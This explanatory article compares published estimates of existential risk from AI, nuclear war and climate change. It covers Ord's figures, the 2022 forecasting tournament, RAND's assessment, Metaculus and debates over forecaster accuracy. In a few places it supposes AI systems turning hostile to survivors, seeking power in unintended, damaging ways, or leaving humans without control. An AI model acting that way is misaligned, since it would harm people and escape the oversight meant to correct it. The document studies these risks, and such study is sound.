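# AI, climate change and great-power war as existential risks: how they are ranked, and why their tipping points are hard to date

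## What makes a risk existential, and what is a tipping point?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. Warnings of such risks go back to the 1950s, when Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and others feared that nuclear weapons might end the species. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) traces the academic field to a 2002 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Researchers also study asteroids, supervolcanoes and engineered diseases, but much of the public argument is about artificial intelligence (AI), climate change and war between great powers, the few states able to fight a major war far beyond their own region (today chiefly the United States, China and Russia). People who seem to disagree about which of these threats is worst are often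 answering different questions, so comparing the threats requires some vocabulary.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Greaves (2023) shows in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that even extinction, the seemingly obvious thing to measure, needs qualification. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the concern must be premature extinction. It also would not be a disaster if our descendants slowly evolved into another species or even, on Greaves's account, if machines replaced us, provided the replacements had the intelligence and the capacity for well-being that made humans matter.

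The repaired idea is still too narrow, because humanity could survive and still lose most of the value of its future. Greaves gives three examples. A nuclear war could leave a small population of subsistence farmers who never rebuild an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime could use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can feed. The broader term "existential catastrophe" covers these cases. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists the forms this could take: extinction, a collapse with no recovery, or a permanent dystopia.

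Defining an existential catastrophe as permanent makes it hard to identify one at the time. If a dictatorship armed with AI took over the world, people living under it might think it very likely to last forever, but they could not know. If it fell after eighty years, it would not have been an existential catastrophe under that definition. Greaves therefore considers definitions based on expected value, meaning the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. Under these definitions, the takeover counts if it makes the future look drastically worse at the time, even if the dictatorship later falls.

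Forecasters need outcomes they can check, so they tend to count deaths. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues later described in a journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025). The tournament brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within a year or two. It defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

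A global catastrophe usually means a worldwide disaster from which recovery is possible. The tournament counts a disaster as a catastrophe only if it kills at least a tenth of humanity, now about 800 million people. The Second World War killed 50 to 80 million, according to Tse (2018), or some 2 to 3% of the people then alive, which is far below that threshold. The tournament's catastrophe figures also include extinction. A worldwide dictatorship that killed few people and lasted forever would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction in the tournament, though Ord and Greaves would both call it existential.

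The choice of outcome can reverse a ranking. Hadshar and the institute report the tournament's results on AI, including the superforecasters' median estimates from 2022 for the period to 2100. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was more likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Dividing the extinction estimates by the catastrophe estimates implies that roughly one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would kill nearly everybody, compared with one AI catastrophe in six, though a ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what any single forecaster believed. A plausible reason for the gap is that a nuclear war stops when the weapons run out, while a hostile AI system might go on acting against the survivors.

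### Direct threats and risk factors

Some dangers could destroy humanity's future by themselves. Others, which Ord calls risk factors, do most of their damage by making another danger more likely or harder to survive. Tse compares risk factors to tobacco, which kills through lung cancer and other diseases. Health researchers can count deaths by disease, and they can also estimate how many deaths would be avoided if nobody smoked. Both counts are sensible, but adding them together would count some deaths twice.

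War between great powers is the standard example of a risk factor. Two large states could fight a long conventional war that killed tens of millions without putting humanity in danger of extinction. The existential worry is what such a war would push them to do. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention the use of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and heavier spending on new and more dangerous ones. In an interview with Fitch, Ord points to two precedents, the invention of the atomic bomb amid great-power war and the Cold War nuclear build-up amid great-power rivalry.

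Nuclear war is listed separately as a direct threat because it could cause extinction in its own way. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight around the world and ruin harvests for years, an effect known as nuclear winter. How severe this would be is poorly understood, so estimates of the risk vary widely. *Nuclear war*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports estimates of the existential risk over the next hundred years from 0.005% to 1%, and settles on about 0.01%.

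This classification is a convention that not everyone follows. Tse describes great-power conflict as both a direct extinction risk and a risk factor. A war between the United States and Russia that turned nuclear would count as both "great-power war" and "nuclear war", so adding the estimates for the two would count some of the same disasters twice. Climate change also has two roles. Ord told Fitch that very severe warming might conceivably end humanity's prospects directly, but that it matters more as a risk factor, because a century of strain and quarrels over who should act would leave states less able to deal with anything else.

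### State risks and transition risks

Dangers also differ in how they build up over time. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from transition risks, also called step risks. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, briefly explains the distinction. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous condition, and it grows for as long as the condition lasts. For example, a large asteroid is slightly more likely to strike the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could happen. A transition risk comes from passing through a change, and people face it once.

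McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, treats nuclear war as a state risk, which accumulates while the arsenals exist. McAleese's example of a transition risk is the creation of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. The risk rises sharply around the time such a system first appears and then stops growing, either because the catastrophe has happened or because a well-behaved superintelligence can prevent later ones.

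The two kinds of risk call for different timing in policy. With a state risk, there is always some reason to end the dangerous condition sooner. With a transition risk, delay does no harm in itself and may give people time to prepare. McAleese estimates that each year of research on making AI pursue the goals people intend might lower the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, while a year of waiting adds about 0.0001% from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards. On these figures, waiting is much safer if only natural hazards are counted. But human-made dangers add far more risk per year than natural ones, and the one-point figure is a guess based on another guess, that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

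Real threats fit these categories loosely. If companies spent decades running powerful AI systems that they only partly controlled, AI would start to look like a state risk.

### From a probability over a century to a probability per year

Most published estimates cover a long period, such as "by 2100". To ask about 2030 a reader has to convert them, and the tool for this is the hazard rate: the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. Call it h. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and if the rate never changes, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times. The probability P that the event happens at some point in those n years is whatever remains:

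P = 1 − (1 − h)^n

Small yearly risks add up. A podcast from 80,000 Hours gives the case of a nuclear war with a 1 in 500 chance each year, which comes to about 18% over a century. (Multiplying 1 in 500 by 100 gives 20%, slightly too much, because the formula counts only the first war.)

The formula can also be used to calculate an annual risk from a cumulative one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. Spread evenly over 78 years, that gives h = 1 − 0.94^(1/78), or about 0.08% a year. At the same rate, the risk over the eight years from 2022 to 2030 is 1 − 0.9992^8, or about 0.6%.

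That last step depends entirely on the rate staying constant, and for AI the forecasters plainly did not think it would. Hadshar reports that the tournament's AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. A constant rate would put about 0.3% of that before 2030. Their actual median for 2030 was 0.02%, some fifteen times lower. The superforecasters' estimates for catastrophe make a good comparison, because the same people answered for both threats. Converted into average yearly rates, their medians come out like this:

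| Period | Catastrophe from nuclear weapons, per year | Catastrophe from AI, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022–2030 | 0.06% | 0.001% |
| 2030–2050 | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| 2050–2100 | 0.04% | 0.03% |

The nuclear column is nearly flat, as one would expect of a state risk, although a year with a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 is far more dangerous than a quiet one. The AI column starts close to zero and jumps about thirtyfold after 2030. In 2022 AI systems could not carry out long plans or run a laboratory, so they could do little to kill a tenth of humanity, but the forecasters expected that to change. Using a constant rate for AI would mean assuming that the systems of 2022 and 2060 are equally dangerous.

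A total for the century therefore gives very little information about any particular decade. Two forecasters can both estimate a 6% risk by 2100, even if one expects superintelligence in the 2070s and puts almost none of that risk before 2030, while the other expects it before 2030 and puts most of the risk there. The tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI has advanced quickly since. Four years have passed without a catastrophe of either kind, but this does little to show who was right, because nearly every forecaster would have predicted none in that time at rates this low.

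### Tipping points

In the strict sense, a tipping point is a threshold in some rising or falling quantity, called the driver, beyond which a change feeds itself. The change then continues even if the driver stops moving, and returning the driver to its earlier level is not enough to undo it. People often use the term more loosely for any large or sudden change.

A shallow lake is a standard example of a tipping point in ecology. Phosphorus washes in from farms, but for years the water stays clear because rooted plants hold down the mud and keep the algae in check. Past a certain level of phosphorus, algae cloud the water and shade the plants, which begin to die. Without plants, waves stir up the mud, which clouds the water further and releases more phosphorus, so more plants die. If farmers then cut their phosphorus to just below the old threshold, the lake stays green. They have to cut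 it much further before the plants return.

Damage can be severe without a tipping point. Seawater expands as it warms, which raises sea level roughly in proportion to the heat absorbed. That could submerge cities, but the expansion never reaches a level where it starts to reinforce itself. A system can also tip without threatening humanity's future, as lakes often do.

Even when a system has a tipping point, "when did it tip?" is ambiguous because it could refer to any of three moments. The first is crossing the threshold, when the driver passes the critical level. In the lake, this might happen one spring, while the plants are still alive and the water is still clear. If the farmers cut their phosphorus hard that summer, the lake may never turn. The second is commitment, when the outcome becomes unavoidable. By then, so many of the lake's plants have gone that no possible cut in phosphorus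 would save the rest. The third is visible collapse, when the water turns green, perhaps two or three summers later.

Commitment usually follows the crossing, but it can also come first. If the soil around the lake already holds enough phosphorus to push it past the threshold, and nobody can keep that phosphorus out of the water, the lake is committed before it reaches the threshold. For a lake, the whole sequence takes a few years. For an ice sheet, centuries or millennia can pass between commitment and the loss of the last ice. Commitment is also harder to date than the other two moments because it depends on what people are able to do. For example, a new way of removing phosphorus from the water would delay it.

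A dated forecast has to pick one of these moments, and the choice can determine the answer. The tournament's questions were about deaths, and therefore about visible collapse. If a chain of events became unstoppable in 2029 and killed a tenth of humanity in the late 2030s, the correct answer for "by 2030" would still be no.

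## How do analysts rank the three risks?

Much of the debate starts from a table of personal guesses in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with human ones, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. Engineered pandemics came second to AI, at 1 in 30, and the total from all causes was 1 in 6. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said that many people cite these numbers even though they come from one person, who could not be a specialist in every field. One motive for the 2022 tournament was to get more systematic forecasts.

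### Ord's revision

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reviewed the same risks but declined to give new numbers. The earlier estimates were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. Ord said that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the picture for AI was mixed.

The case for lowering estimates of climate risk concerned the worst outcomes, where most of the existential danger lies. Emissions were no longer following the highest of climate scientists' standard pathways and were heading somewhere between the two lowest. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The old range left about a 1 in 6 chance of more than 4.5°C, while the newer assessment left only a 5% chance of more than 5°C. Ord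 says that human action helped to lower emissions and so made the world safer, whereas the narrower range is only evidence that the danger had been smaller than people feared.

Nuclear risk rose because Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to fighting one another. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, was also due to expire in February 2026 with no renewal possible, and a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. Ord had kept the 2020 figure low partly because scientists knew of no way a war with existing arsenals could cause human extinction. Much larger arsenals would weaken that reasoning.

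For AI, Ord weighed three developments. Leading developers had moved from game-playing systems, which push towards victory against any opposition, to language models, which absorb a great deal about human values from text and are not inherently agents. Ord thought this shift was good in some ways and bad in others. He thought it was bad that the largest technology companies had begun to race one another, and good that governments had started to treat extinction from AI as a serious subject. The shift to language models has become less reassuring since the talk, because developers have turned the models into agents that carry out long tasks on their own, as Ord thought they might.

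The revision keeps AI first and ranks nuclear war above climate change, whereas the two were level in 2020. Ord's figure for AI was a hundred times his figure for either of the others, so rounding cannot explain AI's lead.

### The tournament of 2022

The XPT collected forecasts from 169 people, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, rather than relying on one person's judgement. They worked in four stages. First, each participant made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and asked for revised forecasts. Next, they merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read other teams' forecasts and revised its own again. The participants wrote more than five million words, and the institute offered bonuses for arguments that persuaded others.

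Paying for accuracy was harder because the answers to questions about 2100 won't be known in time to pay participants. The institute therefore used "reciprocal scoring" for the long-range questions. Participants predicted how the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those with the best predictions earned more.

The median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%. AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, though only about ten of them took part, and superforecasters put it at 0.074%.

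Both groups rated the risk from AI about five times as high as the risk from nuclear war, while Ord rated it a hundred times as high. The nuclear experts' figure for extinction was more than five times Ord's figure for the wider category of existential catastrophe, whereas the AI experts' figure was less than a third of Ord's. For both threats, the experts' estimates were seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters', but the two groups agreed on a figure of about 0.004% for natural hazards such as asteroids. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that natural hazards might be the easiest risks to estimate, because researchers have data on past events.

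Four months of argument hardly changed either side's views. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. Participants who were best at guessing other people's answers tended to give lower estimates themselves. Hadshar reports that the median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth of AI experts, compared with 3% among all the AI experts, but that fifth was only five people. The high-scoring superforecasters did well mainly at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another, so their scores might reflect familiarity with the group more than insight.

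The AI figures also depend on whether forecasters expect very capable AI to arrive at all. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. AGI here means AI that can cheaply and fully replace human labour or that changes the world as profoundly. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants underestimated AI progress. If AGI by 2070 now seems nearly certain, these higher figures are the ones to compare with those for nuclear war, and they widen AI's lead.

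### The missing climate estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the best known on existential risk, does not rank all three threats because it gave no figure for man-made climate change. The institute published estimates of extinction and mass death from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural hazards, and from all causes together. The climate questions it has described since then concern matters such as global temperature, solar and wind power, green hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from the air.

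The superforecasters' totals may include some risk from climate change, but they don't show how much. Their medians for catastrophe from the named causes add up to about 8%, compared with 9.05% for all causes. For extinction, the named causes add up to about 0.47%, compared with 1% for all causes. But the institute asked about the totals separately, and the medians for individual causes need not add up to the median for all causes, so the difference is not a forecast for climate change or any other particular cause.

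In a separate survey that summer, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters whether climate change would be a cause of human extinction by 2100 (*Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change*, 2022). They counted any extinction that would not have happened without climate change, even if a war or an engineered disease was the direct cause. The aggregate forecast was 1%. One forecaster answered 10%, and the rest answered between 0 and 1%, with a median of 0.00055%, or about 1 in 180,000.

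An estimate of 1% for climate change would put it above the tournament's median for AI, while an estimate of 0.00055% would put it far below the median for nuclear war. The lower estimate is more comparable because it is also a median, although it leaves out the most worried forecaster.

To show how such an estimate could be built, one of the forecasters multiplied the chance of extinction from each cause by the share of cases in which climate change would be a necessary factor. For AI, the forecaster assumed a 1 in 100 chance of extinction and a 1% share, which gives 0.01%. For nuclear war, a 1 in 1,000 chance and a 10% share give another 0.01%. With engineered pandemics, nanotechnology, natural hazards and unknown dangers included, the total came to 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,000, almost ninety times the median. The total counts only cases in which climate change contributes to another danger,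 so it overlaps with the figures for AI and nuclear war and cannot be added to them.

### Comparing hazards without a common number

The US government has commissioned a comparison that avoids ranking by probability. In 2022 Congress required an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, and the Department of Homeland Security asked RAND, a research organisation, to produce it. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes. It describes each hazard by its worst consequences, its likelihood and the quality of the evidence.

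They concluded that nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and that severe ecological damage could result in extinction. Estimates of the chance of such a war this century run from negligible to more than 80%. They judged 2°C of warming likely, and catastrophic for some regions but not for the world. They put the chance of warming above 4°C, which could be catastrophic, at under 1%. They did not identify climate change as an existential risk, as a commentary from the think tank AEI points out. They gave no probability for AI because they found little data or rigorous modelling. They thought AI could make the other dangers worse and might also leave humans without control over their own affairs.

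Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not focusing on probabilities. One is that the evidence is too thin. AI is new, supereruptions are rare and ancient, and scientists poorly understand the processes that could produce extreme climate change. Expert estimates would not solve this, because they would deserve little confidence. The other is that the hazards arise in such different ways that comparing them mainly by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal". The team instead asked the same questions about every hazard and traced the steps from cause to harm, which helps show where people could intervene. The Global Challenges Foundation also treats hazards side by side in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, with sections by different specialists on topics from catastrophic climate change to asteroid impacts.

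This approach reflects how little is known better than a table of percentages does. But an official who has to divide a budget between AI and nuclear weapons still needs some view of the relative likelihood of the two risks, and will probably rely on one without stating it.

The RAND team expected the danger from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change to grow over the next decade. The danger from AI also appeared to be growing, but they could not say by how much. Their climate forecast need not contradict Ord, because extreme warming can become less likely even as the expected damage from climate change grows. Ord was asking about the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, which depends on the most extreme warming, while the RAND team also counted damage to economies and ecosystems.

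### A crowd's estimates

By contrast, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), a set of linked questions on a forecasting website, is open to anyone with an account. It defines a global catastrophe much as the tournament did, and forecasters predict what the cause will be if one occurs by 2100. In an undated snapshot, 384 forecasters gave AI a 30% chance of being the cause. Another snapshot ranks all three risks, with AI at 34%, nuclear war at 30% and climate change or geoengineering at 6%.

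In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), forecasters also gave a 45% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would kill at least 95% of people. Combined with the 30% chance that a global catastrophe would be caused by AI, this implies that about one global catastrophe in seven would be an AI disaster that nearly wiped out humanity (0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135). By 2026, the series implied about a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, including about three percentage points from AI.

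Near-extinction is a much broader category than extinction, since a 95% loss of the population would leave about 400 million people alive. At one point the crowd gave complete extinction by 2100 a 0.5% chance on a separate question, while the series implied a 3.5% chance of a loss of at least 95%, and these estimates could both be right. The website's points also give forecasters no incentive to predict extinction, because they would not be alive to receive them.

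| Comparison | Made in | Horizon | Outcome | Method | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ord | 2020 | 100 years | Existential catastrophe | One author's judgement | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| XPT experts | 2022 | To 2100 | Extinction | Median after team debate | 3% | 0.55% | No estimate |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | To 2100 | Extinction | Median after team debate | 0.38% | 0.074% | No estimate |
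| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | To 2100 | Death of over 10% within five years | Median after team debate | 2.13% | 4% | No estimate |
| Good Judgment | 2022 | To 2100 | Extinction with climate change as a necessary cause | Superforecasters | Not asked | Not asked | 1% in aggregate; median 0.00055% without the highest forecast |
| Willis and colleagues | 2024 | 30 years | Global catastrophe or extinction | Review of evidence | Deeply uncertain | Negligible to over 80% for a war this century | Under 1% for warming above 4°C |
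| Metaculus | Undated snapshots | To 2100 | Cause of a global catastrophe, if one occurs | Open crowd | 30–34% | 30% | 6% |

### Criticism of the rankings

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the field producing these estimates depends on a small, unrepresentative group and a narrow "techno-utopian" idea of what the future should be. They also objected to studying hazards one at a time, because a society's weaknesses and the knock-on effects of a shock can matter as much as the shock itself.

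The mix of participants in the tournament supports part of this complaint. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% compared with 19%. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs, and so more likely to accept arguments for high risks.

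Defenders of the field reply that nobody needs a utopian philosophy to fear extinction, which would kill everyone now alive. The superforecasters in the tournament also thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, though few of them had ties to the movement. Membership therefore seems to affect the size of the estimates more than their order. The objection to studying hazards separately is harder to answer, and it matters most for climate change, because a ranking of direct threats leaves out the wars and political failures that climate change helps to cause.

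The philosopher David Thorstad makes a different criticism in his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks*. He argues that leading estimates, including Ord's for climate change, are much too high for the evidence behind them. Ord has always presented his numbers as rough guesses. A defender can also argue that evidence about an unprecedented event is bound to be thin, which justifies uncertainty rather than a low estimate. Lowering the climate estimate would leave AI further ahead in the ranking, but lowering the AI estimate enough would change the order.

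Published estimates for AI differ enough to change its rank. Hadshar lists figures for the period to 2120 that range from Ord's 10% for existential catastrophe to Fodor's 0.0005% for extinction, a factor of 20,000. Fodor's figure would put AI far below the tournament's estimates for nuclear war.

Some analysts break their estimates into steps so that critics can see where the numbers come from and which ones they dispute, though each number is still a judgement. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that it becomes possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI that can plan and act strategically, and then an 80% chance of strong incentives to build and use it. Carlsmith next gave a 40% chance that safe versions are much harder to build than versions that seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use, and then a 65% chance that some systems seek power in ways that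 do great damage, perhaps more than a trillion dollars' worth. Multiplying the four gives about 14%, and Carlsmith's estimate for an existential catastrophe was lower, at 5%.

Vasco Grilo, who writes about existential risk on the EA Forum, thinks the tournament's nuclear estimates are too high. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, Grilo found the nuclear experts' 0.55% especially surprising because it exceeded even Ord's figure, which covers more outcomes. Grilo's own estimates for nuclear war and climate change are far lower. Ten of 161 tournament participants gave nuclear extinction by 2100 a probability of exactly zero, and seven of 163 did so for AI.

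The usual reply to very small estimates is that the model behind them could be wrong. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that it omits something important and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. That is a reason to distrust the one-in-a-billion estimate, but it does not show that 0.55% is right. If Grilo's criticism is correct, nuclear war and climate change fall further behind AI.

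### When the outcome is mass death

Ord and both groups in the tournament rank AI above nuclear war as a risk of extinction or permanent ruin. They agree on the order despite giving very different numbers, partly because some people are generally more pessimistic than others. Participants in the tournament who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so two people could differ tenfold on every risk and still agree about which was worst. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because many of these people have read the same books and heard the same arguments.

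AI's lead shrinks or disappears when forecasters estimate the risk of a catastrophe that causes mass death rather than extinction. The superforecasters reversed their ranking, and the Metaculus crowd rated the two threats almost equally. Experts and superforecasters also disagreed less about catastrophe. The experts' estimate of total extinction risk was six times the superforecasters', but their estimate of total catastrophe risk was only about twice as high.

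Climate change is at a disadvantage when only deaths within five years count. That limit suits a nuclear war, but it would exclude repeated crop failures that killed as many people over fifty years.

Estimates also depend on the time horizon, especially for AI. In a later project, Karger and others brought together 22 people with opposed views of AI risk. The worried group gave a 25% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.1%. The organisers also asked about the next 1,000 years and a broader set of outcomes, which included extinction and the loss of at least half of humanity combined with a large fall in wellbeing. The worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous.

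Tournament participants also said how they would allocate resources, and their answers did not always match their rankings. Even the superforecasters gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. They put nuclear war first only in the survey after the tournament, when they divided $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. Hadshar suggests that they thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall but saw AI as underfunded at the time.

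## Does forecasting skill show whose ranking to trust?

The tournament's experts thought extinction from AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Nobody can score those forecasts before 2100, and even survival until then would tell us little about which group was right, because both thought it very likely (the median forecast was 97% among experts and 99.6% among superforecasters). But the participants also answered questions about the next few years, and some of the answers are now known. If one group had done much better on those, that might be a reason to trust its forecasts for 2100 too.

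### The first 38 results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025. These were about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The researchers scored the forecasts against what happened and measured the gaps between groups in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the scores were spread. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields had almost identical scores. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

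Both groups easily beat the public sample, which Williams describes as college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States. The public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to falling from the middle of the field to the bottom 3%. But individual participants did not beat two rules that need no judgement, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, there is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

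The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have failed badly on some AI questions. For example, no AI system had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2022, so the rule would have predicted that none ever would.

On AI, extrapolating trends is a more serious alternative to judgement. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with figures from Epoch, a research group that tracks AI. Epoch put annual growth in spending on the largest AI training runs at 34% to 91%, while the superforecasters expected 6% to 11% and the experts 6% to 20%. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive run by 2024 was $35 million, but by mid-2023 a leak had put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4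 at $63 million, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

Neither rule can rank the threats up to 2100, because human extinction has no trend to continue and, under the no-change rule, its probability is zero for every cause.

### Errors in opposite directions

Participants underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. In the table, the AI rows show the probability each group assigned to the actual result, and the climate rows show each group's median forecast for 2024.

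| Question | Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition problems) | Well above expectations | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | Well above expectations | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | Above expectations | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad | Reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
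| Carbon dioxide captured from the air | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 million | 0.60 million |

The experts expected faster change in both fields than the superforecasters did. They were therefore less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology, which may partly explain why the two groups' overall scores were level.

The experts gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the result is evidence for the experts' view of how fast AI improves. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, which would require AI to become powerful enough to wipe out humanity and then to do so despite people's efforts to prevent it. A superforecaster could be badly wrong about the speed of progress and still be right that people will keep the resulting systems under control.

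In the later project with 22 people, which Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, much of the disagreement was about that last step. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields, and the worried group gave 88%. Suppose all the risk each group saw by 2100 comes from AI that powerful. If both groups became certain that such AI would arrive, and changed nothing else, the sceptics' risk estimate would rise only from 0.1% to about 0.11%, and the worried group's from 25% to about 28%.

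A sceptic who was surprised by the results of 2025 still has some reason to raise an estimate for 2100, though benchmark scores alone cannot show by how much. The sceptics were nearly as worried as the other group about the next thousand years, so their low estimate for this century depends on danger arriving slowly. Faster progress also leaves less time to make the systems safe.

### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

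The researchers also divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of long-run risk. The best short-run forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the worst. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

With 169 participants, a correlation has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 0.15, so a strong link between skill and worry would probably have shown up, but a weak one might not have. Luck also affects the accuracy scores, which makes any link look weaker. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, about the smallest that a sample this size can detect.

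The choice of questions is a bigger problem, and more participants would not fix it. Morris, writing with the institute, notes that experts and superforecasters disagreed strongly about extinction but gave similar answers to many of the short-run questions, so the results of those questions cannot favour either group. People who expected little to change also did well on many of the resolved questions. Expecting little change produces low estimates of extinction too, but its success over two or three years is hardly a test of whether it works for an unprecedented event over eight decades.

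In this tournament, participants with better records on short-term questions did not tend to give lower estimates of the risk. This removes one common reason for siding with the superforecasters, their short-term record, but it doesn't show that the two groups are equally right about 2100.

### Why few participants changed their minds

The scores could not settle the disagreement, and neither did debate, for which several participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions and would have preferred to concentrate on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. As quoted in *The Extinction Tournament*, McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and found that many superforecasters suspected recent AI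 progress was hype of the kind that had led to disappointment before.

Others described their experience in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One said their teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". This person spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they no longer remembered the details clearly. Another had never seen an exchange of written comments change anyone's mind on a subject this complex, and wanted calls instead.

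Experts also dropped out at a higher rate, which left fewer specialists to make their case. One participant thought this contributed to the stalemate but that other causes mattered more, including experts' tendency to overrate dangers and superforecasters' tendency to underrate them. The same participant wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Selection may also have contributed. If the experts who joined were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, part of the disagreement came from temperament, and evidence about AI would not easily change it.

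The project with 22 people was partly a test of these explanations. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI risk. By the end, they largely understood the other side's arguments but had barely changed their views. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the researchers considered four hypotheses: that participants had not engaged properly with each other's arguments, had different expectations for the next few years, had different expectations for the long run, or had different general views of the world, such as how well governments respond to danger. Karger thought the evidence favoured the last two.

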